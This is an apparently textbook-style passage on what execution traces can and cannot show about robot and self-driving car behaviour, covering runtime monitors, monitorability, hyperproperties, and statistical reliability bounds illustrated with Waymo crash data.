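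| 1 | B | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | B | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | Dock | 3 | +∞ | 1 | +∞ |
| 4 | Dock | 10 | +∞ | 10 | +∞ |
| 5 | C | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | C | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | Dock | 3 | +∞ | 1 | +∞ |

The margin of the whole trace is the smallest entry, which is 4 if a move uses as much battery as the model assumes and 3 if it actually uses 4 units. The margin falls by only 1 because the robot leaves for each site with a full battery, so each low point comes after one move. If the robot drove straight from B to C, the errors from two moves would add up, and the margin after it inspected C would fall from 0 to −2.

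A margin of 4 also means that the verdict would still hold if the gauge read up to 4 units too high. But the margin depends on how the requirement is written. Suppose "away" means "at least 1 metre from the dock", with a margin measured in metres. When the robot is at the dock with a charge of 3, the margin of "not away" is 1 metre and the margin of "charge ≥ 2" is 1 unit of charge, so the larger of the two is 1. The whole trace then has a margin of 1 whether a move uses 3 or 4 units of charge, because the calculation compares metres with units of charge.

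Margins can also locate near misses. *FixDrive* (2025), a paper on repairing the behaviour of automated cars, applies the requirement "always speed < 60" to a car whose speed rises by 1 km/h at each step, from 0 to 90. With a warning threshold of 5, the near miss comes at step 55 and the violation at step 60. A margin of zero can mean either violation or satisfaction, so the checker then has to go back to the requirement. The car has a margin of zero at exactly 60 and violates its requirement, while a robot with a charge of exactly 2 also has a margin of zero but satisfies its rule.

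### Checking while the machine runs

The backward method needs the end of the trace, which does not exist while the robot is still driving. A monitor that works during the run can return three verdicts, which *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines by the possible continuations of the trace: "true" if every continuation satisfies the requirement, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "not yet known" otherwise. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) points out that this method cannot work for some requirements, such as that a drone arrive at and leave its destination infinitely often.

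A monitor can reach these verdicts with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that can move from one to another at each reading. For the charge rule, the automaton needs only two states. It starts in "not yet known" and moves to "false" at the first reading with charge below 2 away from the dock. It never reaches "true", since a later reading could always break the rule. For "the robot eventually inspects C", the states are "not yet known" and "true". *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) notes that no continuation can change a "true" or "false" verdict, so the automaton stays in either state once it gets there.

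More complicated requirements need a program to build the automaton. The program constructs one automaton for traces that satisfy the requirement and one for traces that violate it. It then finds the states from which each outcome is still possible. The verdict is "false" once the trace can no longer satisfy the requirement, and "true" once it can no longer violate it.

Another technique, formula progression, rewrites the requirement after each reading into what the rest of the run must satisfy. Once the robot has inspected B, "eventually inspect B and eventually inspect C" becomes "eventually inspect C". *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) proves this technique sound and complete for finite traces, with the proofs checked in Isabelle/HOL.

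The monitor needs to store only the automaton's current state, not the trace. For the charge rule, that takes one bit. If the monitor gets one reading a minute, it can check that the robot returns within 60 minutes by counting the minutes since departure. That takes 62 states, including one for "at the dock" and one for "violated", which fit in six bits. The automaton can be far larger than the formula, but engineers build it before the run.

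Exact verdicts can take a lot of computation because they depend on every possible future. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) notes that they require a PSPACE-complete algorithm, which puts the problem in the same complexity class as deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution. A simpler set of rules takes polynomial time but misses some verdicts. For example, the requirement "the robot eventually recharges, or it never does" is true of every run, so an exact monitor returns "true" at once, but the simpler rules cannot establish that the requirement is always true.

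Monitors on aircraft must also run in predictable time and memory. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. Copilot translates each monitor into a C program and rejects any monitor that depends on future values or on an unlimited history. The C program keeps past readings in fixed-length buffers. For example, a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures stores five numbers and overwrites the oldest at each step.

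NASA's Langley Research Center flew Copilot monitors on drones. The monitors received data from other flight software and warned before a dangerous mode change, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To support the case for flying them, Scott and colleagues used a tool that proves that the C program behaves like the original monitor. During development, the tool found errors in Copilot itself. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1 where the language's definition gave 0. The proof still relies on a standard C compiler being correct. The evidence that the monitors use limited time and memory came from randomised tests and measurements.

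### What happens between readings

If a move uses 4 units of charge, the robot's trace has a margin of 3, but the robot would break the rule. The trace records the robot's state only at the end of each action. On the drive home from B, the charge falls from 5 to 1, and the robot is away from the dock until it arrives. If the charge falls steadily, it is below 2 for the last quarter of the drive. The trace shows only the robot at B with a charge of 5 and then at the dock with a charge of 1, where the rule no longer applies. Measured at every moment instead of at the trace's eight states, the plan's margin is 1 if a move uses as much charge as the model assumes, and −1 if it uses 4 units.

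Suppose the drive takes 8 minutes, so the charge falls by 0.5 a minute. If the gauge records a value every 4 minutes, the readings are 5, 3 and then 1 at the dock, and the log passes. If it records a value every minute, the reading at minute 7 is 1.5, and the checker finds the violation.

To rule out a violation between readings, the checker also needs a limit on how fast the quantity can change. Away from the dock the charge can only fall, so any violation the log misses must happen between the last reading before arrival and the arrival itself. If the charge can fall by at most 0.5 a minute and readings are a minute apart, a last reading of at least 2.5 guarantees that the charge stayed at or above 2. If readings are four minutes apart, the last reading must be at least 4.

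A quantity that can rise as well as fall may violate a requirement between two readings that meet it. If the quantity changes by at most *r* per second and two readings *u* and *v* are *d* seconds apart, it could have fallen as low as (*u* + *v* − *rd*)/2 between them. Suppose a robot must stay 0.5 metres from people, and the distance can change by at most 1 metre per second. If two readings of 0.6 metres are taken a second apart, the distance could have fallen to 0.1 metres between them. If they are taken a tenth of a second apart, it cannot have fallen below 0.55 metres.

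Readings can also be missing or arrive late. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) handles this by evaluating formulas on what the monitor has received so far, with "unknown" as a third truth value. If the robot is at C and its charge reading is missing, the charge rule is unknown at that position. A reading below 2 elsewhere on the road still makes the whole requirement false. If there is no such reading, the result stays unknown until the missing value arrives or other information determines the result. If the next reading is 4 and the robot has not returned to the dock, the missing reading must have been at least 4, because the charge cannot rise on the road.

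Waiting does not help if a sensor has failed permanently. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for such cases, including "unknown, but it will never be violated from the monitor's point of view". If the robot's location sensor had failed this way, a monitor could never confirm a violation of the charge rule, since any low charge reading might have been taken at the dock. An ordinary "not yet known" would leave the operator waiting for a "false" verdict that could not come.

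### Checking traffic rules

Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, checked the manoeuvres that an automated car might choose before it carried one out. Their traces do not contain exact positions. Each state records whether the car is behind, in front of, to the left of or to the right of each other road user, and whether it is on a crosswalk or an ordinary stretch of road. They wrote three rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic in LTL:

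- Do not overtake a vehicle on its right, except in congested traffic.
- Do not overtake a vehicle that is immediately before a pedestrian crossing.
- Do not drive over a crossing in front of a pedestrian.

With *b*, *r* and *f* for behind, right and in front, the first rule forbids a pattern outside congested traffic:

G ¬(*b* ∧ X(*b* U (*r* U *f*))).

The trace *b*, *r*, *r*, *f* violates the requirement, however long the car stays on the right. The trace *b*, *b*, *r*, *b* satisfies it, because the car drops back. The trace *r*, *r*, *f*, *f* also satisfies it, because the car was already on the right when the trace began.

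That last case leaves a loophole. A car that replans every few seconds might legally move into the right lane under one plan, then legally pass under a new plan whose trace begins in that lane. Together the two moves make up the forbidden manoeuvre, but neither trace contains both. Esterle and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding past states to each trace.

They tested the method in simulation on three road scenes. Each plan covered 4 seconds, in steps of 1 or 0.5 seconds, and the program checked every possible sequence of states:

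| Scene | Step | Traces | Traces that satisfy the rules | Time per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, two other vehicles | 1 s | 16 | 16 | 0.044 s |
| Two lanes, two other vehicles | 0.5 s | 672 | 640 | 0.045 s |
| Two lanes with a crossing, one other road user | 1 s | 139 | 83 | 0.022 s |
| Two lanes with a crossing, one other road user | 0.5 s | 75,441 | 35,531 | 0.024 s |
| Three-lane highway, two other vehicles | 1 s | 76 | 61 | 0.043 s |
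| Three-lane highway, two other vehicles | 0.5 s | 4,240 | 1,840 | 0.046 s |

Checking one trace took about 22 milliseconds for each other road user. At that speed, checking all 75,441 traces for a 4-second plan would take about half an hour. Many of the traces are near-duplicates that differ only in when the car changes lane. Most of the time per trace was probably overhead, because the program wrote a new file and started a general-purpose model checker for each one. Checking ten rules instead of three made no significant difference to the time. *GARV* (2026) timed a monitor for robot plans in 28 cases and found that it took less than a millisecond per call on average, but the traces averaged fewer than three actions and each call was timed only once.

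Esterle and colleagues dealt with the gaps between time steps by marking all the space that another road user was predicted to occupy during each step. This avoids missing a vehicle between two instants, but longer steps block more of the road and can rule out otherwise possible manoeuvres. The logic they used is defined on infinite traces, so they extended their finite ones by repeating the last state forever, which they say may cause inaccuracies with the "next" operator.

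*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor used in real cars at a national competition in China. Twenty automated driving systems drove on real roads through 15 scenarios, with computer-generated traffic added to each system's input. The monitor, carried in the car's boot, compared the paths of the car and the virtual traffic with the traffic rules for each situation. It detected illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double solid lines, by 17 of the 20 systems. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crossings.

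Jian and colleagues used a language model to derive the temporal-logic rules from Chinese traffic law, which saves labour but can produce the wrong requirement. In a separate test, the model's requirements were scored against ones written by people on a measure of word overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. They scored 0.73 for what a driver must do and 0.77 for what a driver must not do. Experts confirmed the violations that the monitor reported in the field. The scenarios were designed to provoke violations, so the 85% is not an estimate of how often these systems break the law in ordinary traffic.

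## What can a passing trace never establish?

In the Chinese road competition, one illegal manoeuvre across lane markings in an accurate log was enough to refute the claim that a driving system never makes such manoeuvres. The monitor detected none by three of the systems, but their logs show only that each system can drive these scenarios without one, and it might still cross a double line the next day.

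Let *T* be the set of all runs a system can produce and *P* the set of all runs that satisfy a requirement. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, count a requirement as holding for a program when every run in *T* is also in *P*. One trace bears on three different statements:

| Statement | In symbols | Effect of one trace |
|---|---|---|
| Every run is safe | ∀*t* ∈ *T*: *t* ∈ *P* | A bad trace refutes it; a good trace does not prove it |
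| Some run is unsafe | ∃*t* ∈ *T*: *t* ∉ *P* | A bad trace proves it; a good trace does not refute it |
| Some run is safe | ∃*t* ∈ *T*: *t* ∈ *P* | A good trace proves it |

A system can have both safe and unsafe runs, so one passing trace doesn't show that every run is safe. Many passing traces can justify some confidence, but only with a statistical argument that has its own assumptions.

One good trace would be enough if *T* had only one member. This can happen in a domain model, where a planner with no randomness returns the same plan each time for a given start and goal, and the model predicts one trace for that plan. But the real robot's runs vary with the battery, the floor and small delays. One good trace is also enough to show that a suitable run exists. The valid seven-action plan proves that, in the model, the robot can inspect both sites and get home.

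### Which requirements can a finite log settle?

Alpern and Schneider treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A log is a finite beginning of such a sequence, and their definitions of safety and liveness depend on how that beginning could continue.

In symbols, *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ,

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ *P*.

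Here σᵢ is the first *i* states of σ, and β is any infinite continuation. *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation that satisfies it:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ *P*.

A passing log therefore establishes a safety property such as the charge rule only up to its last entry, even for Tuesday's run alone.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement *P* on single runs combines a safety property *S* with a liveness property *L*, so that a run satisfies *P* exactly when it is in both. *S* is the smallest safety property that contains *P*, and it consists of all runs whose every finite beginning can be extended to a run in *P*. *L* consists of the runs in *P* and all runs outside *S*, so any run in both *S* and *L* must be in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be extended to a run in *L*: either some continuation is in *P*, or all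 continuations are outside *S*.

The rule "stay out of C until you have inspected B" has a safety part, that the robot does not enter C before it inspects B, and a liveness part, that it eventually inspects B. A log can reveal a violation of only the safety part. A robot that stays parked at the dock forever breaks the rule, but no log of it, however long, can establish that.

Some requirements are the other way round from safety, in that a finite log can confirm them whenever they are true. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call these guarantee properties. For the robot, the possibilities are:

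| Requirement | Can a log refute it? | Can a log confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The charge never falls below 2 away from the dock | Yes | No |
| The robot eventually inspects C | No | Yes |
| The robot inspects C within the first hour | Yes | Yes |
| The robot stays out of C until it has inspected B | Yes | Yes |
| The robot returns to the dock infinitely often | No | No |

The one-hour requirement always gets a verdict by the end of the hour, but the rule about staying out of C may never get one, as with the parked robot. A "yes" in the last column applies only to a single run, so a log confirming that the robot inspected C on Tuesday doesn't show whether it will inspect C on Wednesday.

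### When no log ever gives a verdict

A requirement is monitorable if watching a run can show whether it is met. Amjad and colleagues make this precise with three kinds of log. A log is good if an exact monitor would return "true" on it, bad if the monitor would return "false", and ugly if no further observation could make it good or bad.

On the weakest definition, a requirement is monitorable if at least one good or bad log exists. A stricter definition, from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, requires that no log be ugly, so that a verdict always remains possible. The requirement "the robot's first move is to B, or it returns to the dock infinitely often" meets the weakest definition because a first move to B confirms it immediately. It fails the stricter one because, after any other first move, it holds only if the robot returns to the dock infinitely often, which no log can confirm or rule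 out.

After any log, the robot could shuttle between B and the dock forever, which satisfies "infinitely often", or drive to B and stay there, which violates it. Every log is therefore ugly. The same is true for a very common form of requirement, that every request eventually gets an answer. An open request may still be answered, and a new request may go unanswered no matter how many earlier ones were answered.

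Researchers do not agree on which definition of monitorability to use. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "failure never occurs, and success eventually does". A monitor can report a failure when it sees one. It cannot report a run that waits forever with neither failure nor success, and it cannot confirm that a run meets the requirement, because a failure may still follow a success. Some definitions accept this requirement as monitorable, while others reject it because the monitor catches neither all violations nor all satisfying runs. Aceto and colleagues note that under the loosest definition, where a monitor only has to avoid wrong verdicts, every requirement is monitorable, since a monitor that never gives a verdict would qualify.

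Some monitors instead give a provisional verdict, which applies only if the run stops now. Amjad and colleagues show how arbitrary this verdict can be, using a light that flashes on and off. If the requirement is that the light be on infinitely often, the verdict is true when the log ends with the light on and false when it ends with the light off, even though the light behaves the same way throughout. An engineer would do better to require that the light never stay off for more than a minute, because a log can show a violation of that requirement.

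### Requirements that compare runs

So far, each requirement has applied to one run at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies requirements on a system's whole set of runs, *T*. An ordinary requirement *P* is a set of allowed runs, and a system satisfies it if *T* ⊆ *P*. A hyperproperty *H* is a set of allowed sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if *T* ∈ *H*. The paper's main example is secrecy.

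Suppose that site C sometimes holds a valuable shipment, and that people who see the robot drive past must not learn when. The planner has this information and sends the robot to C first whenever there is a shipment:

| Run | Shipment at C | Order of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | No | B, then C |
| Tuesday | Yes | C, then B |

In both runs the robot inspects both sites, obeys the charge rule and returns to the dock, so each log passes every check. But anyone who compares the two logs can work out what a first trip to C means.

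The requirement that this pair violates is called observational determinism. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes it in a temporal logic that can refer to several runs at once:

∀π ∀π′: (*l*π ↔ *l*π′) → G(*o*π ↔ *o*π′).

Any two runs π and π′ with the same public inputs *l* must have the same publicly visible outputs *o* at every step. Here the public inputs are the map, the goal and the starting charge, and the visible output is the robot's location. The Monday and Tuesday runs have the same public inputs, but the robot's locations differ after the first move.

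No rule about single runs can replace this secrecy rule. A planner that always visits B first keeps the secret, and so does one that always visits C first, so a rule about single runs would have to allow both Monday's run and Tuesday's. It would then also pass the planner that produces both runs, even though that planner reveals the secret.

A passing trace also cannot establish that a planner responds similarly to similar inputs. Finkbeiner lists robustness, the requirement that a disturbance should not push a system far from its expected course, among the hyperproperties. A planner might send a robot to B first when its charge is 10 and to C first when its charge is 9. Both plans may be valid, but a second robot that shares the corridor and expects the usual order could still meet the first one head-on.

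A change that only removes possible runs can also break secrecy. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a program may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A new version always outputs the secret bit, which reveals it, even though every run of the new version was already possible in the old one. Similarly, a planner that may choose either order of visits, whatever is at C, could start to leak if an update made the order depend on the shipment's location. An engineer who compared each new run with the approved old ones would find nothing unusual.

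### What sets of traces can do

Comparing logs can still refute many of these requirements. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement *k*-safety if at most *k* finite traces are enough to demonstrate any violation. Observational determinism is 2-safety, since Monday's and Tuesday's logs together can show a violation. If a system stores a secret in *k* shares, the requirement that its runs never collectively output all the shares is *k*-safety. Clarkson and Schneider also prove that a system satisfies a *k*-safety requirement exactly when *k* copies of it, running side by side, satisfy a corresponding ordinary safety property.

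A checker can use the same idea on logs. It lines up two logs, such as Monday's and Tuesday's, and treats them as one trace whose states are pairs, so the table method for single traces still works. With 1,000 logs, there are 499,500 pairs to check, which is manageable if the logs are short. Even if every pair passes, the next run may conflict with an old one.

No finite set of logs can settle certain other comparisons between runs. One is whether the mean response time over all runs is at most one second. However slow the logged runs are, enough fast ones later could bring the mean down. Another is the requirement that anything outsiders see the robot do could also have happened with no shipment at C, which means that every run needs a matching run without that shipment. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) explain in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*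 that a monitor with only logs can never report a violation of such a requirement, because the missing match might still appear in a later run. The monitor can't confirm the requirement either, because a later run might have no match.

Chalupa and colleagues give the monitor a generator, a function that constructs traces to compare with the observed one. If the generator constructs at least every run that the robot could make with no shipment at C, and none of them looks like Tuesday's run, the violation is certain. If the generator leaves out a possible run, the monitor may raise a false alarm. The verdict therefore depends partly on the logs and partly on knowledge about the system that somebody supplied in advance.

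### Two planners with the same log

A log contains the actions that the planner chose in the states that arose. It does not contain the actions that the planner would have chosen elsewhere. Consider a "homing" planner for the inspection robot, which is a policy with four rules:

- At a site that still needs inspecting, inspect it.
- At an inspected site, drive to the dock.
- At the dock with work left, recharge if the charge is below 9. Otherwise drive to the next site, B before C.
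- At the dock with no work left, stop.

A "shortcut" planner follows the same rules, except that it sends the robot straight to C if the robot is at B with a charge of 5 and has inspected only B.

When the mission starts with a charge of 10, both planners produce the valid seven-action plan. The robot has a charge of 6 after inspecting B, so the exception never applies. The logs are identical, and so is the result of every check on them. But if the mission starts with a charge of 9, the runs separate at the third step:

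| Step | Homing planner | Charge after | Shortcut planner | Charge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move to B | 6 | Move to B | 6 |
| 2 | Inspect B | 5 | Inspect B | 5 |
| 3 | Move to dock | 2 | Move to C | 2 |
| 4 | Recharge | 10 | Inspect C | 1 |

The homing planner goes on to finish the mission. The shortcut planner breaks the charge rule and strands the robot at C.

The model has 132 states, and the first log covers 8 of them. In 88 of the others, the robot has enough charge to choose among three actions, so 3⁸⁸ different policies, or about 10⁴², would produce that log. Many of these policies differ only in states that would rarely or never arise. The count also assumes that a planner always does the same thing in the same state. A planner that searches until a time limit may return a different plan when its computer runs more slowly, so it may act differently next time even in a state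 the log covers.

A trace also omits the reason for each choice. At B with a charge of 6, the homing planner sends the robot back because it always does so after an inspection. Another planner might make the same move because it calculates that the robot could not get home after a trip to C. With a new battery that holds 20 units, the second planner would send the robot straight to C, while the homing planner would still send it back to the dock first. An engineer needs the planner's code or a record of its calculations to predict the effect of the new battery.

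### Can one run reveal others?

A technique called predictive analysis can infer other possible runs from the log of a single run. Engineers mostly use it on concurrent programs, in which several tasks run at once. The tool works out other orders in which the logged events could have happened and checks those too.

Suppose the robot's executive has one task that locks the wheels and then the camera, and another that locks the camera and then the wheels. In the logged run, the first task released both locks before the second began, so the log passes. But if the tasks overlap, the first can lock the wheels while the second locks the camera, and each then waits forever for the other. The lock orders in the passing log are enough to prove that the executive can deadlock. Tests easily miss such faults, as they did with Remote Agent's deadlock.

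The inference is sound if every program that could have produced the logged run could also have produced the reordered one. The tool must keep each task's events in order, and each task must read the same values as before, unless a different value could not affect what the task does next. If the second task had waited for a "finished" signal from the first, the deadlock could not happen, and a sound tool would not report it. On a robot, tasks also affect each other through the physical world. A gauge that read 7 after the drive to B would have read 10 before it, so the tool cannot simply move that reading earlier.

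Predictive analysis can thus find a failing run by reordering the events of a passing one. If no reordering fails, the result covers only reorderings of the events in that log, not all possible runs. Checking even those reorderings can take a lot of computation. Predicting data races, in which two tasks use the same memory without coordination, is NP-complete in general, so the most thorough tools usually work on short stretches of a log.

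When the technique analyses only the log, it cannot distinguish the homing planner from the shortcut planner, because their logs are the same. A prediction that the robot would run out of charge at C would be wrong for the homing planner, so a sound tool cannot make it for either planner. A tool that also analyses the program's code can infer more runs, because it can determine which values affect which decisions. To find the exception at a charge of 5, someone has to examine the shortcut planner's code or run the planner from a state that leads to the exception.

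## How much do many passing runs show?

Passing runs cannot rule out a later failure, but many of them are evidence that the machine rarely fails. A robot that breaks a rule on about half its missions, for example, would almost never complete 1,000 missions without a violation. Under certain assumptions, it is easy to calculate a likely upper bound on the failure rate.

### The zero-failure bound

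Suppose each run fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. One run passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a tester rules out any value of *p* that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound has 95% confidence, which means that someone who applies the method to many systems will set the bound too low for at most 5% of them. This is not a 95% probability that this particular robot is within its bound, because that probability also depends on what was known about the robot beforehand.

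| Failure-free record | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 hours | About 1% per hour, or one failure in 100 hours |
| 10,000 simulated missions | About 0.03% per mission, or one failure in 3,300 missions |
| 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | One failure per billion hours |

The number of runs in the first row is roughly the amount of testing in which Remote Agent's deadlock did not appear. The second row's bound is lower, but it still allows about two failures a week among 100 robots that each carry out ten missions a day. If one of the 10,000 missions fails, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 4.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

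### Can testing reach one failure in a billion hours?

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot feasibly show that software is as reliable as life-critical systems require. Such systems have traditionally had to keep the probability of failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, a system fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

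Engineers usually repair a program when it fails, so its reliability should improve during testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from this improvement. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the requirement allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The trend reaches that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

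Having three teams write separate versions of a program, and following the majority, does not avoid the problem. The versions may fail on the same inputs, because programmers may make similar mistakes or find the same inputs difficult. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, at least two versions would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that showing joint failures to be rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

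They find an exception for a program that runs rarely in use but takes little time to test. At one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. A planner that produces one plan a day is closer to this case than a flight controller is, and a plan validator can check its answers with little computation. But a planner may need minutes for each answer, and a test of the whole machine cannot run faster than the machine. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but concedes that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

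### Miles without a driver

*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, does the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. Putting those rates into the zero-failure formula gives the first row below. The other rows allow for failures during the test.

| What the driving should show, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
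|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a test with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The human fatality rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car with a rate below the 1994 figure could still be above the 2013 one. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate a car's safety before release by test-driving alone.

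When they wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
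| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. It derives the human benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Police never hear of many minor crashes by human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. That figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities, but without the correction the difference in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

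The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169.

Waymo acknowledges that it does not have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell, and was struck by another vehicle. If that crash counts, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

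The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers judged which crashes in the data an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Across all automated vehicles, 22% of 736 crash reports met that standard. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of this kind per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The 68% reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers' rate, though the sample was small.

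The choice of roads may account for part of the difference. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Jacobs also notes that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* cites the safety researcher Phil Koopman, who would compare the cars with a "careful and competent" driver. Nobody has mileage figures for careful drivers alone, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. Insurance data offer a partial substitute. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

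There is therefore strong evidence that this fleet has had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the same kinds of street. Because the difference is so large, detecting it took far fewer miles than detecting a 20% improvement would have. But most of the miles were driven after the cars had entered public service, so they could not have informed the decision to release the cars. The result also applies to only one company. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that American companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crash each operator has, which doesn't require mileage but cannot show how often crashes happen.

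### Sampling runs from a model

In a simulation, engineers can produce runs much faster than on the road. Statistical model checking samples runs at random from a model with probabilities, checks each one against the requirement, and uses the proportion of violations as an estimate of *p*. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, limits the error. With *N* independent runs, the chance that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2*N*ε²). To keep that chance below δ, the checker needs

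*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so *N* is 18,445. *N* does not depend on the size of the state space, so it is the same whether the inspection robot has two sites or 50, although each run of the larger model takes longer.

An exhaustive search that finishes without finding a violation proves that the model has no violations, not even improbable ones. Sampling only estimates the probability of a violation to within a margin of error, with a 5% chance that the estimate is off by more than that margin. If all 18,445 runs pass, the zero-failure bound still allows a violation in about one run in 6,000. Sampled runs must also end, so they cannot directly check that the robot returns to the dock infinitely often.

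Sampling runs from a model requires a probability for everything that can vary. If a person may or may not step into the corridor, an exhaustive search can check both cases without a probability for either. To sample runs, somebody has to decide how often people step out, and the estimate depends on that decision.

Halving the error in an estimated probability requires four times as many runs. Estimating the probability to within one in a billion would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ runs.

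### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more frequent in the simulation, then correcting the estimate for that change. Suppose each move by the inspection robot normally uses 3 units of charge but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using 4. The robot leaves the dock with 10 units, inspects a site and drives back. Its charge falls below 2 on the road only if both moves use 4, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million trips to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

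If half of all simulated moves use 4 units instead, a quarter of the trips will violate the rule. Each violation is (0.5/0.001)² = 250,000 times as likely in this simulation as in the original model, so it counts as 1/250,000 of a violation. The average is still one in a million, but 300 trips are enough for the same standard error.

Importance sampling needs fewer runs, but its estimate is accurate only if the model's probabilities are. If a wet floor makes both moves expensive on the same trip, the true probability could be close to one in 1,000, a thousand times the estimate. Importance sampling can also miss a type of failure that the altered simulation rarely or never produces. The samples may then vary little and still give an estimate that is far too low.

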